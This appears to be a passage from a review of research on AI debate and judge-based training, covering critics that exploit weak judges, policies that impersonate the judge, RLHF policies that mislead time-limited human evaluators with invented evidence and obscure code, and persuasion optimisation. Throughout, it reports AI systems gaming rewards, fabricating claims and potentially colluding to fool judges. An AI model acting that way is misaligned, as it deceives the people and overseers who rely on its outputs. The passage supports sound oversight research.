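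Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied what happens as the difference in reward between rejecting and accepting a false answer shrinks. They first trained a small model to accept another model's false answers to health questions. They then used reinforcement learning to undo this, with a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. Accepting a false health answer earned 0 with probability *c* and 1 otherwise. Rejecting it therefore earned *c* more on average, at every value of *c* tested, from 0.1 to 1.

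As *c* fell, the model recovered less of its ability to detect false answers, relative to a model that had never learned to accept them. Even with *c* = 1, it was still improving after 6,380 steps. Training with a reward that always favours the right behaviour can therefore still be too slow to be useful. Lowering *c* also made the reward noisier, and Brown and colleagues could not separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller difference.

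### What went wrong in the game

Wells and colleagues attribute this failure more to the rules of the game than to the particular judge. The critic earned reward only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, so agreeing with a correct solution meant losing. The prompts included a note about seeking the truth, but the reward didn't enforce it. Kenton and colleagues also saw the adversarial reward override an instruction to be honest. Their critic became more aggressive with a longer word limit, although proposer accuracy stayed stable.

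The critic also had the advantage of always speaking last. This was true in the two-turn version too, but the four-turn version also let it hold back an objection until the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues saw similar behaviour with both judges and expect it with other models and tasks. If they are right, a stronger judge might delay the problem without fixing it.

The researchers propose penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. Simultaneous statements would stop the critic from saving its attack for when the proposer can't reply, but both statements could still contain unfounded claims. The penalty addresses those claims, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every critique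 spurious, and the judge may be as easy to sway on that question as on the original one. The researchers don't know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or only lead to subtler failures.

If ground truth is available for some questions, a developer can reward the critic for being right. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the comparison model, which had not been trained to accept false answers, learned under this reward with *c* = 1 to detect about 90% of false health answers, compared with 56% for the original model. The reward also penalized it for rejecting true answers, so it could not succeed by rejecting everything.

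Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to look for hidden misbehaviour in other models. When rewards scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model gave better results. To keep false alarms low, Rosu and Wang also needed to include models with no hidden misbehaviour. When these made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. The equivalent for debate would be to include solutions known to be correct and reward the critic for accepting them. This would not settle whether the critic would stay honest on questions without known answers.

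A developer could also leave the critic untrained, so that it cannot learn what sways the judge. Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain in proposer accuracy from optimizing the critic, but notes that its questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, for a benefit to appear. An untrained critic also could not adapt if the proposer learned arguments that the critic could not answer.

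Designing the incentives carefully may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report misaligned incentives in another form of debate, even though they matched the rewards closely to the theory behind it.

### Whether bad verdicts matter if answers improve

Wells and colleagues suggest that a protocol that produces a dishonest critic and a less accurate judge may be acceptable if the developer plans to discard the critic after training and use only the proposer's solutions. They still think the critic's exploitation of the judge may be their most important finding.

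The plan fails if the developer also wants to use debate after training to decide which answers to trust, because the judge would reject many of the best solutions. As the proposer improved, the judge's rejections would become even less informative. Training one model to play both roles, as Brown and colleagues did, is also risky because the updates that reward unfounded attacks change the same weights the model uses to write solutions.

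On most questions debate is intended for, nobody could check that proposer accuracy was still rising. Wells and colleagues suggest mixing in some questions with known answers and periodically checking the judge on them, which would have revealed the falling accuracy in the four-turn run. The developer should measure how often the judge accepts correct solutions separately from how often it accepts wrong ones, since the judge's overall accuracy can fall by 25 points, as in the example above, without changing what the proposer learns.

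### How much the runs can support

The main comparison used one random seed per method, so the order of the curves might change if it were repeated. The researchers say that their other runs were consistent with it, but also that they were partly aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one, so the experiment doesn't show that training the critic helped. Debate's advantage over consultancy might come from the prompts or from having any critic at all.

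MATH is also an old benchmark that current models have nearly saturated, which makes it a favourable test. When most attempts are already correct, a judge needs only a slight preference for correct solutions to push the policy in the right direction. Developers have trained so heavily on datasets like this that the researchers had trouble finding tasks with a clear ground truth and room to improve. The researchers are mainly interested in open-ended research tasks, where a critic can always claim that something is missing and the judge has no final answer to check.

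The version of Qwen used for the debaters was not trained for long reasoning, and each private reasoning passage and each public turn was limited to 768 tokens. Some of the proposer's improvement may have come from learning to solve problems within this limit. The limit may also make it easier for a critic to call a solution wrong than to find an error in it, so a model that reasons at length might learn better criticism, or more convincing false criticism.

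Brown and colleagues provide some independent support for the rise in proposer accuracy. They first trained the same base model to answer incorrectly, then trained it through a similar form of debate on multiple-choice questions. On questions where it was told to answer normally, its average accuracy over eight runs with four different judges rose back towards its original level. The choice of judge made little difference. But the model was recovering knowledge it already had, and its critic had to give its own answer, so the critic could not win just by attacking whatever the proposer wrote.

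## Debate and a single-player baseline under a weak frozen judge

The critic trained on MATH problems persuaded its judge to reject correct solutions, even as the proposer's solutions improved. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar experiment on harder problems, in which the judge's verdicts were much more reliable, but only once the researchers limited how many words the critic could write. Their critic also earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solution. A proposer trained against the same judge without a critic soon learned to win approval for wrong answers.

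### One judge, with and without a critic

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private dataset similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Half were for training and half for validation. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

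Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

- **Baseline.** The proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but uses a model's verdicts in place of human ratings.
- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge rules.
- **Debate with rebuttal.** The proposer also replies to the critique, so it has the last word.

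They also trained a policy with RLVR to estimate the best result the other methods could reach. The three judged protocols used reference answers only for measurement.

One model played both proposer and critic under different prompts, and each player could reason privately before writing. The judge ruled on every exchange eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If the proposer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces noise in the reward but does not remove the judge's systematic errors.

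The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is harder than the judge's task in debate theory, where it would just have to check the disputed step. A flawed step doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, so a judge that has spotted one may still need to solve the problem itself.

For each training problem, the algorithm picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it, and continued each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributed to the update. In the two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained solutions and the other half trained critiques. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its baseline value to keep two-player training stable.

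### Rising reward and falling accuracy

In the baseline, the average reward on validation problems kept rising. The share of correct solutions rose and then fell, while the judge's MCC declined steadily. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as this decline in MCC during training.

When reward rises and accuracy falls, the judge must be accepting many wrong answers. Suppose the proposer wins a share *R* of the votes and a share *p* of its answers are correct. Even if the judge accepts every correct answer, its false positive rate must be at least

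$$\frac{R - p}{1 - p}$$

With a hypothetical average reward of 0.90 and an accuracy of 70%, the judge would be accepting at least two thirds of wrong answers.

With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards.

The win rate between two players can stay stable while both improve at the same speed. To check whether each player was still learning, the researchers matched saved versions of it with slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. The players showed no clear sign of cycling, in which each keeps switching to a strategy that beats the other's latest one. The researchers don't know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with RLVR.

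The slower updates complicate the comparison. With a lower learning rate and half of each batch, the debate proposer had undergone less optimization than the baseline at any given step, so we would expect some delay in exploiting the judge. Delay alone should have produced the same peak at a later step. Debate's peak was higher, which suggests that the critic did more than slow the proposer down. However, a lower learning rate can also change where a run ends up, and the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the lower rate. Comparing the protocols at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, rather than at equal training steps, would better separate the two explanations.

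### Two points higher, with no decline

| | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The researchers summarize the gain as the share of the gap between the baseline and RLVR that debate recovers. With the unrounded figures, this is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

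Their analysis gives debate a 99.87% chance of having a higher peak than the baseline. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent when they mostly depend on how hard the problem is. The 45% is much less certain than the difference in peaks, because it also depends on a single RLVR run. Combining the margins of error for all three figures, again as if every answer were independent, gives the 45% a range of roughly 17% to 79%.

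How the researchers located the peaks may have helped debate slightly. For each run, they found the stretch of training with the best validation results and reported accuracy on that same stretch. This makes every method look a little better than it is, but it favors a curve that stays near its peak for longer, because more of its stretches could score highest by chance.

Kenton and colleagues consider debate's lack of a decline more important than its two extra points. A developer with reference answers could stop the baseline at its peak and lose only those two points, but a developer without them would see the reward still rising and have no reason to stop as the policy got worse. With debate, stopping at almost any point after accuracy levelled off would have given about the same result. The practical difference between the methods is therefore larger than the two-point gap between their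 peaks, and it grows as long as the baseline keeps declining. It is unknown how long debate could hold its accuracy in a much longer run.

### What the policies wrote

The baseline policy learned to add commentary that approved its own solution, written in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained this impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the proposer's steps.

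The problem in one published transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch, which gives 128. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon, and including these cases gives 704. After its solution, the policy wrote a long passage in which an imagined critic found no flaws and an imagined judge approved the logic. The real judge went through the same steps and accepted 128.

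Tricks like this work on almost any problem. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the gap between training and validation reward was large for RLVR and much smaller for the baseline. They conclude that it is easier to learn a way of convincing the judge that generalises to new problems than to learn mathematics that generalises. They warn that a few prompts on which the judge is exploitable could therefore affect a policy's behaviour much more widely. The usual check for overfitting, which compares reward on training and held-out problems, would not have revealed the exploitation, because the baseline's smaller gap made it look healthier than the policy trained on reference answers.

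With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same tricks late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, and this persuaded the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording in problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic behaved this way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution.

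In two other transcripts, the judge ruled correctly. In one, the proposer minimized an expression by assuming that a bound could be reached. The critic explained, within its 100-word limit, that no valid numbers reach it, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. In the other, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the accusation. The researchers chose both transcripts to illustrate the behaviour they saw, so these cases do not show how often the judge got such disputes right.

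### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems to depend more on the debate. They tested this by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's MCC held up best in debate with a rebuttal, less well in debate without one, and worst in the baseline. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

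Training with the rebuttal under the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one from two-turn debate under the full judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for preserving accuracy. This would make sense if the proposer can learn from a poor judge that still favours correct solutions, as in the earlier example of the harsh critic.

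The rebuttal did not help in preliminary runs with the full judge, where two-turn debate had already maintained the judge's performance. Elasky and colleagues also saw no effect from rebuttals, but their players were untrained. Rebuttals may become more useful once training has taught the critic to make false accusations, because the proposer then has something to correct.

The rebuttal may also have helped by slowing the training of the first solution. With three turns to choose from, the algorithm updated that solution on only a third of the problems, compared with half in two-turn debate, so the proposer may have taken more steps to find the judge's weaknesses. The results don't separate this effect from the effect of the rebuttals' content.

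The transcripts offer only limited evidence that better arguments made the difference. Under the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The false claims easily swayed the judge when there was no rebuttal. When there was one, the proposer used the same kind of emphasis and made accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

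In one case, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but didn't name an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution in a few sentences. The rebuttal countered an empty objection and gave the judge little information that wasn't already in the solution. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement in judging a tentative positive sign, but say that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

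### Players told to mislead

The researchers also tested whether the training reward could overcome instructions to behave badly. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones.

Accuracy started much lower than under the same protocol with ordinary prompts but recovered to a similar peak. Early in training, the proposer made unexplained leaps to wrong answers and sometimes revealed its instructions in the solution. Later it ignored those instructions and solved the problems normally. The researchers think solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

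In the baseline with the weakened judge, the instruction delayed the exploitation. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its reward was already high, which left less to gain from exploiting the judge.

Training did not correct the critic in the same way. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse than it did with an ordinary critic, though the proposer's accuracy improved by about as much. The reward conflicted with only half of the critic's instructions. The critic lost reward when it defended a wrong solution but could earn reward by attacking a correct one, so training did not discourage false accusations that worked.

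The researchers describe these prompts as a relatively mild test and leave misalignment learned in training to future work. A model that ignores a prompt when the reward contradicts it might still keep a learned tendency to deceive. In a post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. Their plan therefore depends on starting with models that don't yet collude and training them in a way that prevents collusion.

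### Alternatives that worked less well

The researchers also tried alternatives to a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it judged better and 0 to the other. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. Instead, the policy exploited the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of verdicts. The policy learned the judge's preferences more efficiently from comparisons, but those preferences depended on things other than correctness.

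In another, the proposer had to break its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and later fell faster. The researchers speculate that the formatting rules left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a frozen critic, did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. This is plausible, since a frozen critic can't adapt, but optimizing the critic brought no significant gain in the best-of-*N* experiments, possibly because the optimization pressure there was much weaker. The evidence against frozen critics is weak, because it comes from preliminary runs that the paper mentions only briefly.

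### Rewarding the critic for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in debate training. To test whether the critic could have done better, the researchers froze a proposer and trained only the critic, this time using reference answers.

They first rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on validation problems, so the policy could recognize correct solutions. They then rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly at this task.

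The two rewards measure different tasks, so their levels aren't comparable, but the slow progress on persuasion suggests that finding the answer was not the critic's main difficulty. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial assessment. Either way, a more capable critic would not necessarily lead to better verdicts.

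This result complicates the proposal to reward critics for being right on problems with known answers, because the critic still has to learn what will convince a particular judge. In ordinary debate the critic always argues for rejection, which is easier, and it can succeed by finding either an error in the solution or a weakness in the judge.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. They report in their post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, whereas the proposer must prepare for any possible attack.

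It is less clear why accuracy fell, because a critic that always wins should only stall the proposer's learning. The judge may have begun to reject correct solutions more often than wrong ones, or training the critic to write long attacks may have damaged the weights it shared with the proposer.

The remedy was to limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and going over it brought a penalty proportional to the excess. Private reasoning had no word limit, so the critic could search for an error at length before writing its critique.

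Earlier debate experiments had also used word limits. The rules Michael and colleagues gave their AI debaters set hard limits on words and quotations for both sides. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer's solution had no word limit, so the rule favoured the proposer, to offset the critic's advantage.

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them, and that finding suitable restrictions takes care and iteration. They also acknowledge that a short limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand it.

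One could therefore object that the word limit, not debate, produced the paper's main result, since the same two-player game failed without the limit. The researchers also tuned the game until it worked, but tuned each of the simpler alternatives much less. On this view, the paper shows that researchers can restrict a critic until it does little harm, which is a weaker claim than that debate prevents exploitation.

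The limit can't explain the whole result, however. It applied only to critiques and rebuttals, so it didn't directly prevent the proposer from impersonating the judge. The proposer stopped relying on that trick only in the runs with a critic. According to Kenton and colleagues, every policy they trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it. The result also didn't depend on one exact limit, since runs with all three limits showed similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. The critic and the limit were probably both necessary. There was no baseline with a limit on solution length, which would show how much of the protection comes from giving a player less room to influence the judge.

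A word limit that works for one judge may not work for another. At 150 words, the critic could occasionally dominate the debate even against the full judge. Against the weakened judge, its bluffs succeeded despite the word limits. A more persuasive critic might need even fewer words. The critic trained on MATH problems had up to 768 tokens for each public turn, several times the length of a 100-word critique, so the looser limit may be one reason it overwhelmed its judge. The two experiments can't establish this, because they also used different models and problems.

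A developer without reference answers could notice some of these failures. If the critic wins almost every debate while its critiques keep getting longer, something has probably gone wrong. The baseline has no such warning sign, because its reward also rises when training succeeds. But the developer would still have to choose a limit without knowing how often the critic should win, and too strict a limit could let wrong solutions through unnoticed.

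Kenton and colleagues want to try debate next on tasks such as judging the quality of writing or open-ended research, where no program can check the result. They suggest training with smaller models and replacing ground truth with a stronger judge that is not used in training. On such tasks, explaining a good objection may take far more than 150 words.

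## Human evaluators after a model is trained for human approval

In the debate training runs above, a language model gave the verdicts. Some of the tricks that worked on it, such as including praise in a solution as if the judge had written it, would probably not fool a person. But people also make errors, and RLHF trains models for human approval.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. They distinguish three kinds of reward: true correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and an automatic score that imitates such verdicts, used because people are too slow to rate every output during training. The policy receives only the automatic score, so it can mislead people only if what it learns from that score also works on evaluators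 who took no part in training.

### Two tasks and three reward signals

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY with two options per question. The policy, based on Llama 2 7B, chose an answer and argued for it without an opponent, as in open consultancy. They trained it separately against two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about QuALITY stories. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

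For programming, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B on APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 hidden tests each. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators worked in a pilot study. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest hidden tests, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

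| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students with Python experience |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pay per verdict | $3 if right, $1.50 otherwise | $1 to $9, depending on correctness and stated confidence |
| Means of checking | the full story | running the program on their own tests |

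After a trial round, the researchers removed evaluators who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. For 250 questions per task, the remaining evaluators judged outputs from before and after training. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output.

### More approval for the same number of correct answers

Training made people approve of the outputs more often but barely changed how many were correct.

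| | Questions, reward from QuALITY verdicts | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The rise in the error rate is the evaluators' exploitability under this training, between 7.4 and 15.6 points. The table also shows roughly where the extra approval came from. If the share of correct outputs stayed exactly the same, then, as shares of all outputs,

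$$\text{extra wrong outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2}$$

$$\text{extra correct outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2}$$

Nearly all of the extra approval after training went to wrong outputs. In programming, evaluators accepted about 14 points more wrong programs and no more correct ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they accepted 8.4 points more wrong answers and 1.0 point more correct ones. With the other reward model, they accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer correct ones.

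Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the two-option questions, the model therefore defended the same wrong answer both times, so the increase of about 24 points in the false positive rate comes from its arguments alone.

The evaluators served as a second judge that the policy had not trained against, as GPT-4o did for the NYU debaters. Approval from these evaluators rose with the reward even though correctness did not, so a developer who took their approval as a sign of real progress would have been wrong.

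### Careless evaluators or harder errors

The evaluators might have made more mistakes because they put in less effort, or because a few were easily swayed. To check the second possibility, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after the model was trained. It rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators under the two question-answering rewards and for 90% in programming. The average increase was significant in all three cases, though only narrowly in programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

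Evaluators did not put in less effort either. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The evidence is weaker for question answering, because evaluators used their full three minutes with both models and could not have spent longer on the harder outputs.

The outputs give clearer evidence that the errors had become harder to find. On one problem, the starting model wrote a wrong program that passed 58.3% of the hidden tests. The program was divided into clear parts, so evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow. Evaluators gave up reading it and wrote their own tests, all of which it passed. Training had not included these tests, but the reward had favoured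 programs that pass simple ones.

In question answering, both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence. The starting model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

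As a control, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning to train the same models on true correctness, and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imitation rewards, so the damage came from what the reward measured.

Evaluators also expressed more confidence in wrong outputs after training, but the pay scheme makes this hard to interpret. In programming, evaluators earned $9 for a fully confident verdict if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, while "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator who thought the chances were even would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence levels as probabilities.

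They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had an AUC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A method that detects errors a model was deliberately trained to make may therefore miss errors that arise as a side effect of training.

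### A reanalysis of the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But after going through the original study's code, they argue that its training was too unusual to show how strong this effect is in practice.

In question answering, both reward models received only the question, the options and the policy's response, not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. A policy that can't work out the answer can gain reward only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and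 colleagues reran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study, but the trained policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before it answered. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%.

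Chandna and colleagues attribute the original exploitation entirely to the missing information, but another of their runs does not support this. When they removed the information again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing information explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly. The original decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or prompts, which suggests that the result is fragile.

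Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also pointed out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text describes the training as standard and doesn't discuss the omission.

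The reanalysis retrained only one of the three policies and did not repeat the human evaluations. For programming, it found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are milder, so the programming result is the stronger of the two. However, the original researchers had built the programming reward to copy a shortcut they had seen evaluators take. The result therefore shows that training can exploit a human shortcut when the reward contains it, but not how often rewards learned from ordinary human feedback contain such shortcuts.

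The human measurements are still valid, and they show that these policies misled people who were paid to find the right answer. However, the reanalysis undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would also mislead people, or would do so as much.

### What the time limit contributes

Unlike the reward models, the question-answering evaluators had access to the story, but they had only three minutes. At 250 words a minute, a person could read about a fifth of a typical story in that time. Most evaluators must have relied heavily on the model's argument, which training had made more convincing.

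QuALITY's correct answers are the ones that several readers chose without a time limit, so the evaluators could have avoided most of their errors with enough time. The time limit made them easier to mislead, and training taught the policy to write misleading arguments. The study tested only one limit per task, so it does not show how much a longer one would have helped. Extra time may do little to protect evaluators from misleading arguments on problems that people can't solve even with unlimited time.

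Many experiments, such as the early reading-comprehension studies with 90 seconds for the story, give people a few minutes to judge the output of an assistant that nobody has trained for their approval. Like other static tests, these experiments can't measure exploitability. Before the model was trained for approval, evaluators in the Chatbot Arena condition accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers. Repeating that test with more people would have made this figure more precise, but it could not have shown that the same kind of evaluators would accept 70.2% after the model was trained. Testing several time limits wouldn't have shown this either, because people may do better with ten minutes than with three and still make errors that a policy could learn to cause.

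Short sessions also can't show whether people would learn to recognize a policy's misleading outputs. Someone who evaluated hundreds of outputs from one policy, and learned afterwards which were wrong, might start to distrust the statistics it cites. Anthropic's debaters stopped benefiting from their stylistic tricks once the judge trained alongside them. Wen and colleagues collected the evaluators' verdicts after training, so the evaluators had no chance to correct the reward.

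### Models optimized to change opinions

Researchers have also optimized models directly on people's reactions, but mostly to change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

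With two open Llama models, this best-of-*N* selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. Selection had a much smaller effect on commercial models, possibly because their drafts varied less.

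Selection favoured replies with more claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion across their experiments. False claims don't seem to explain why the selected replies were more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. They lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product. If so, optimizing for people's reactions can make a model less truthful even when falsehoods bring no extra reward.

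*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared expert human persuaders with models that were prompted, but not trained, to persuade people with information. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had been paid to research the issues in advance. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

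The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues placed on their critic had a similar effect. But the researchers here changed the AI's message length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

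People also had little sense of when they were being told something false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had "lied or made things up". This is worrying for any process that relies on people noticing falsehoods, though participants were asked to discuss an issue and give their opinion, and people paid to check claims might notice more.

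Participants in the persuasion studies rated their agreement with political positions, which have no reference answer, so the experiments can't measure the accuracy of their judgments. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence may have judged well, and in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The persuasion studies show that models can influence people and that optimizing for influence can make the models' claims less accurate, but they don't show that a careful judge trying to find the right answer would make more mistakes.

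### Debaters trained on human verdicts

We found no study that trained debaters by reinforcement learning against human judges, though one may exist. The NYU debaters trained against a judge model trained on human verdicts. One of the reward models that Wen and colleagues used was also trained on such verdicts, but the policy optimized against it had no opponent.

Cost is one obstacle, though probably not a decisive one. The NYU run used roughly 20,000 judged debates. At three minutes per verdict, people would need about 1,000 hours to judge that many, compared with 150 hours for the entire human evaluation by Wen and colleagues. At the rates they paid for question answering, the verdicts would cost between $30,000 and $60,000, which a large developer could afford. Each round of training would also have to wait for the verdicts, and three minutes may be too short to judge a full debate.

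An opponent with access to the story could have told the evaluators that a statistic was invented. It is unknown whether an opponent trained for the same evaluators' approval would do this reliably, or would learn to make false accusations as the critic trained on MATH problems did.

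## Models trained on verdicts given without a reference answer

A developer can remove people from training by having a model grade its own answers. This needs no labelled data, but it assumes that the model can recognize a correct answer without a reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou tested this assumption by training models on their own verdicts and checking the results against an answer key that the judge never saw.

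### One model as policy and judge

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scored each answer between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. DPO raised the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected answer to the same question.

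Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and tested the models on 1,319 new questions. The share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, while the share that were correct fell from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The model did so badly because Zhou had switched off its reasoning and told it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working. Zhou did this deliberately, because a policy that is usually wrong produces many answers that the judge might wrongly accept.

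### How large the gap can get

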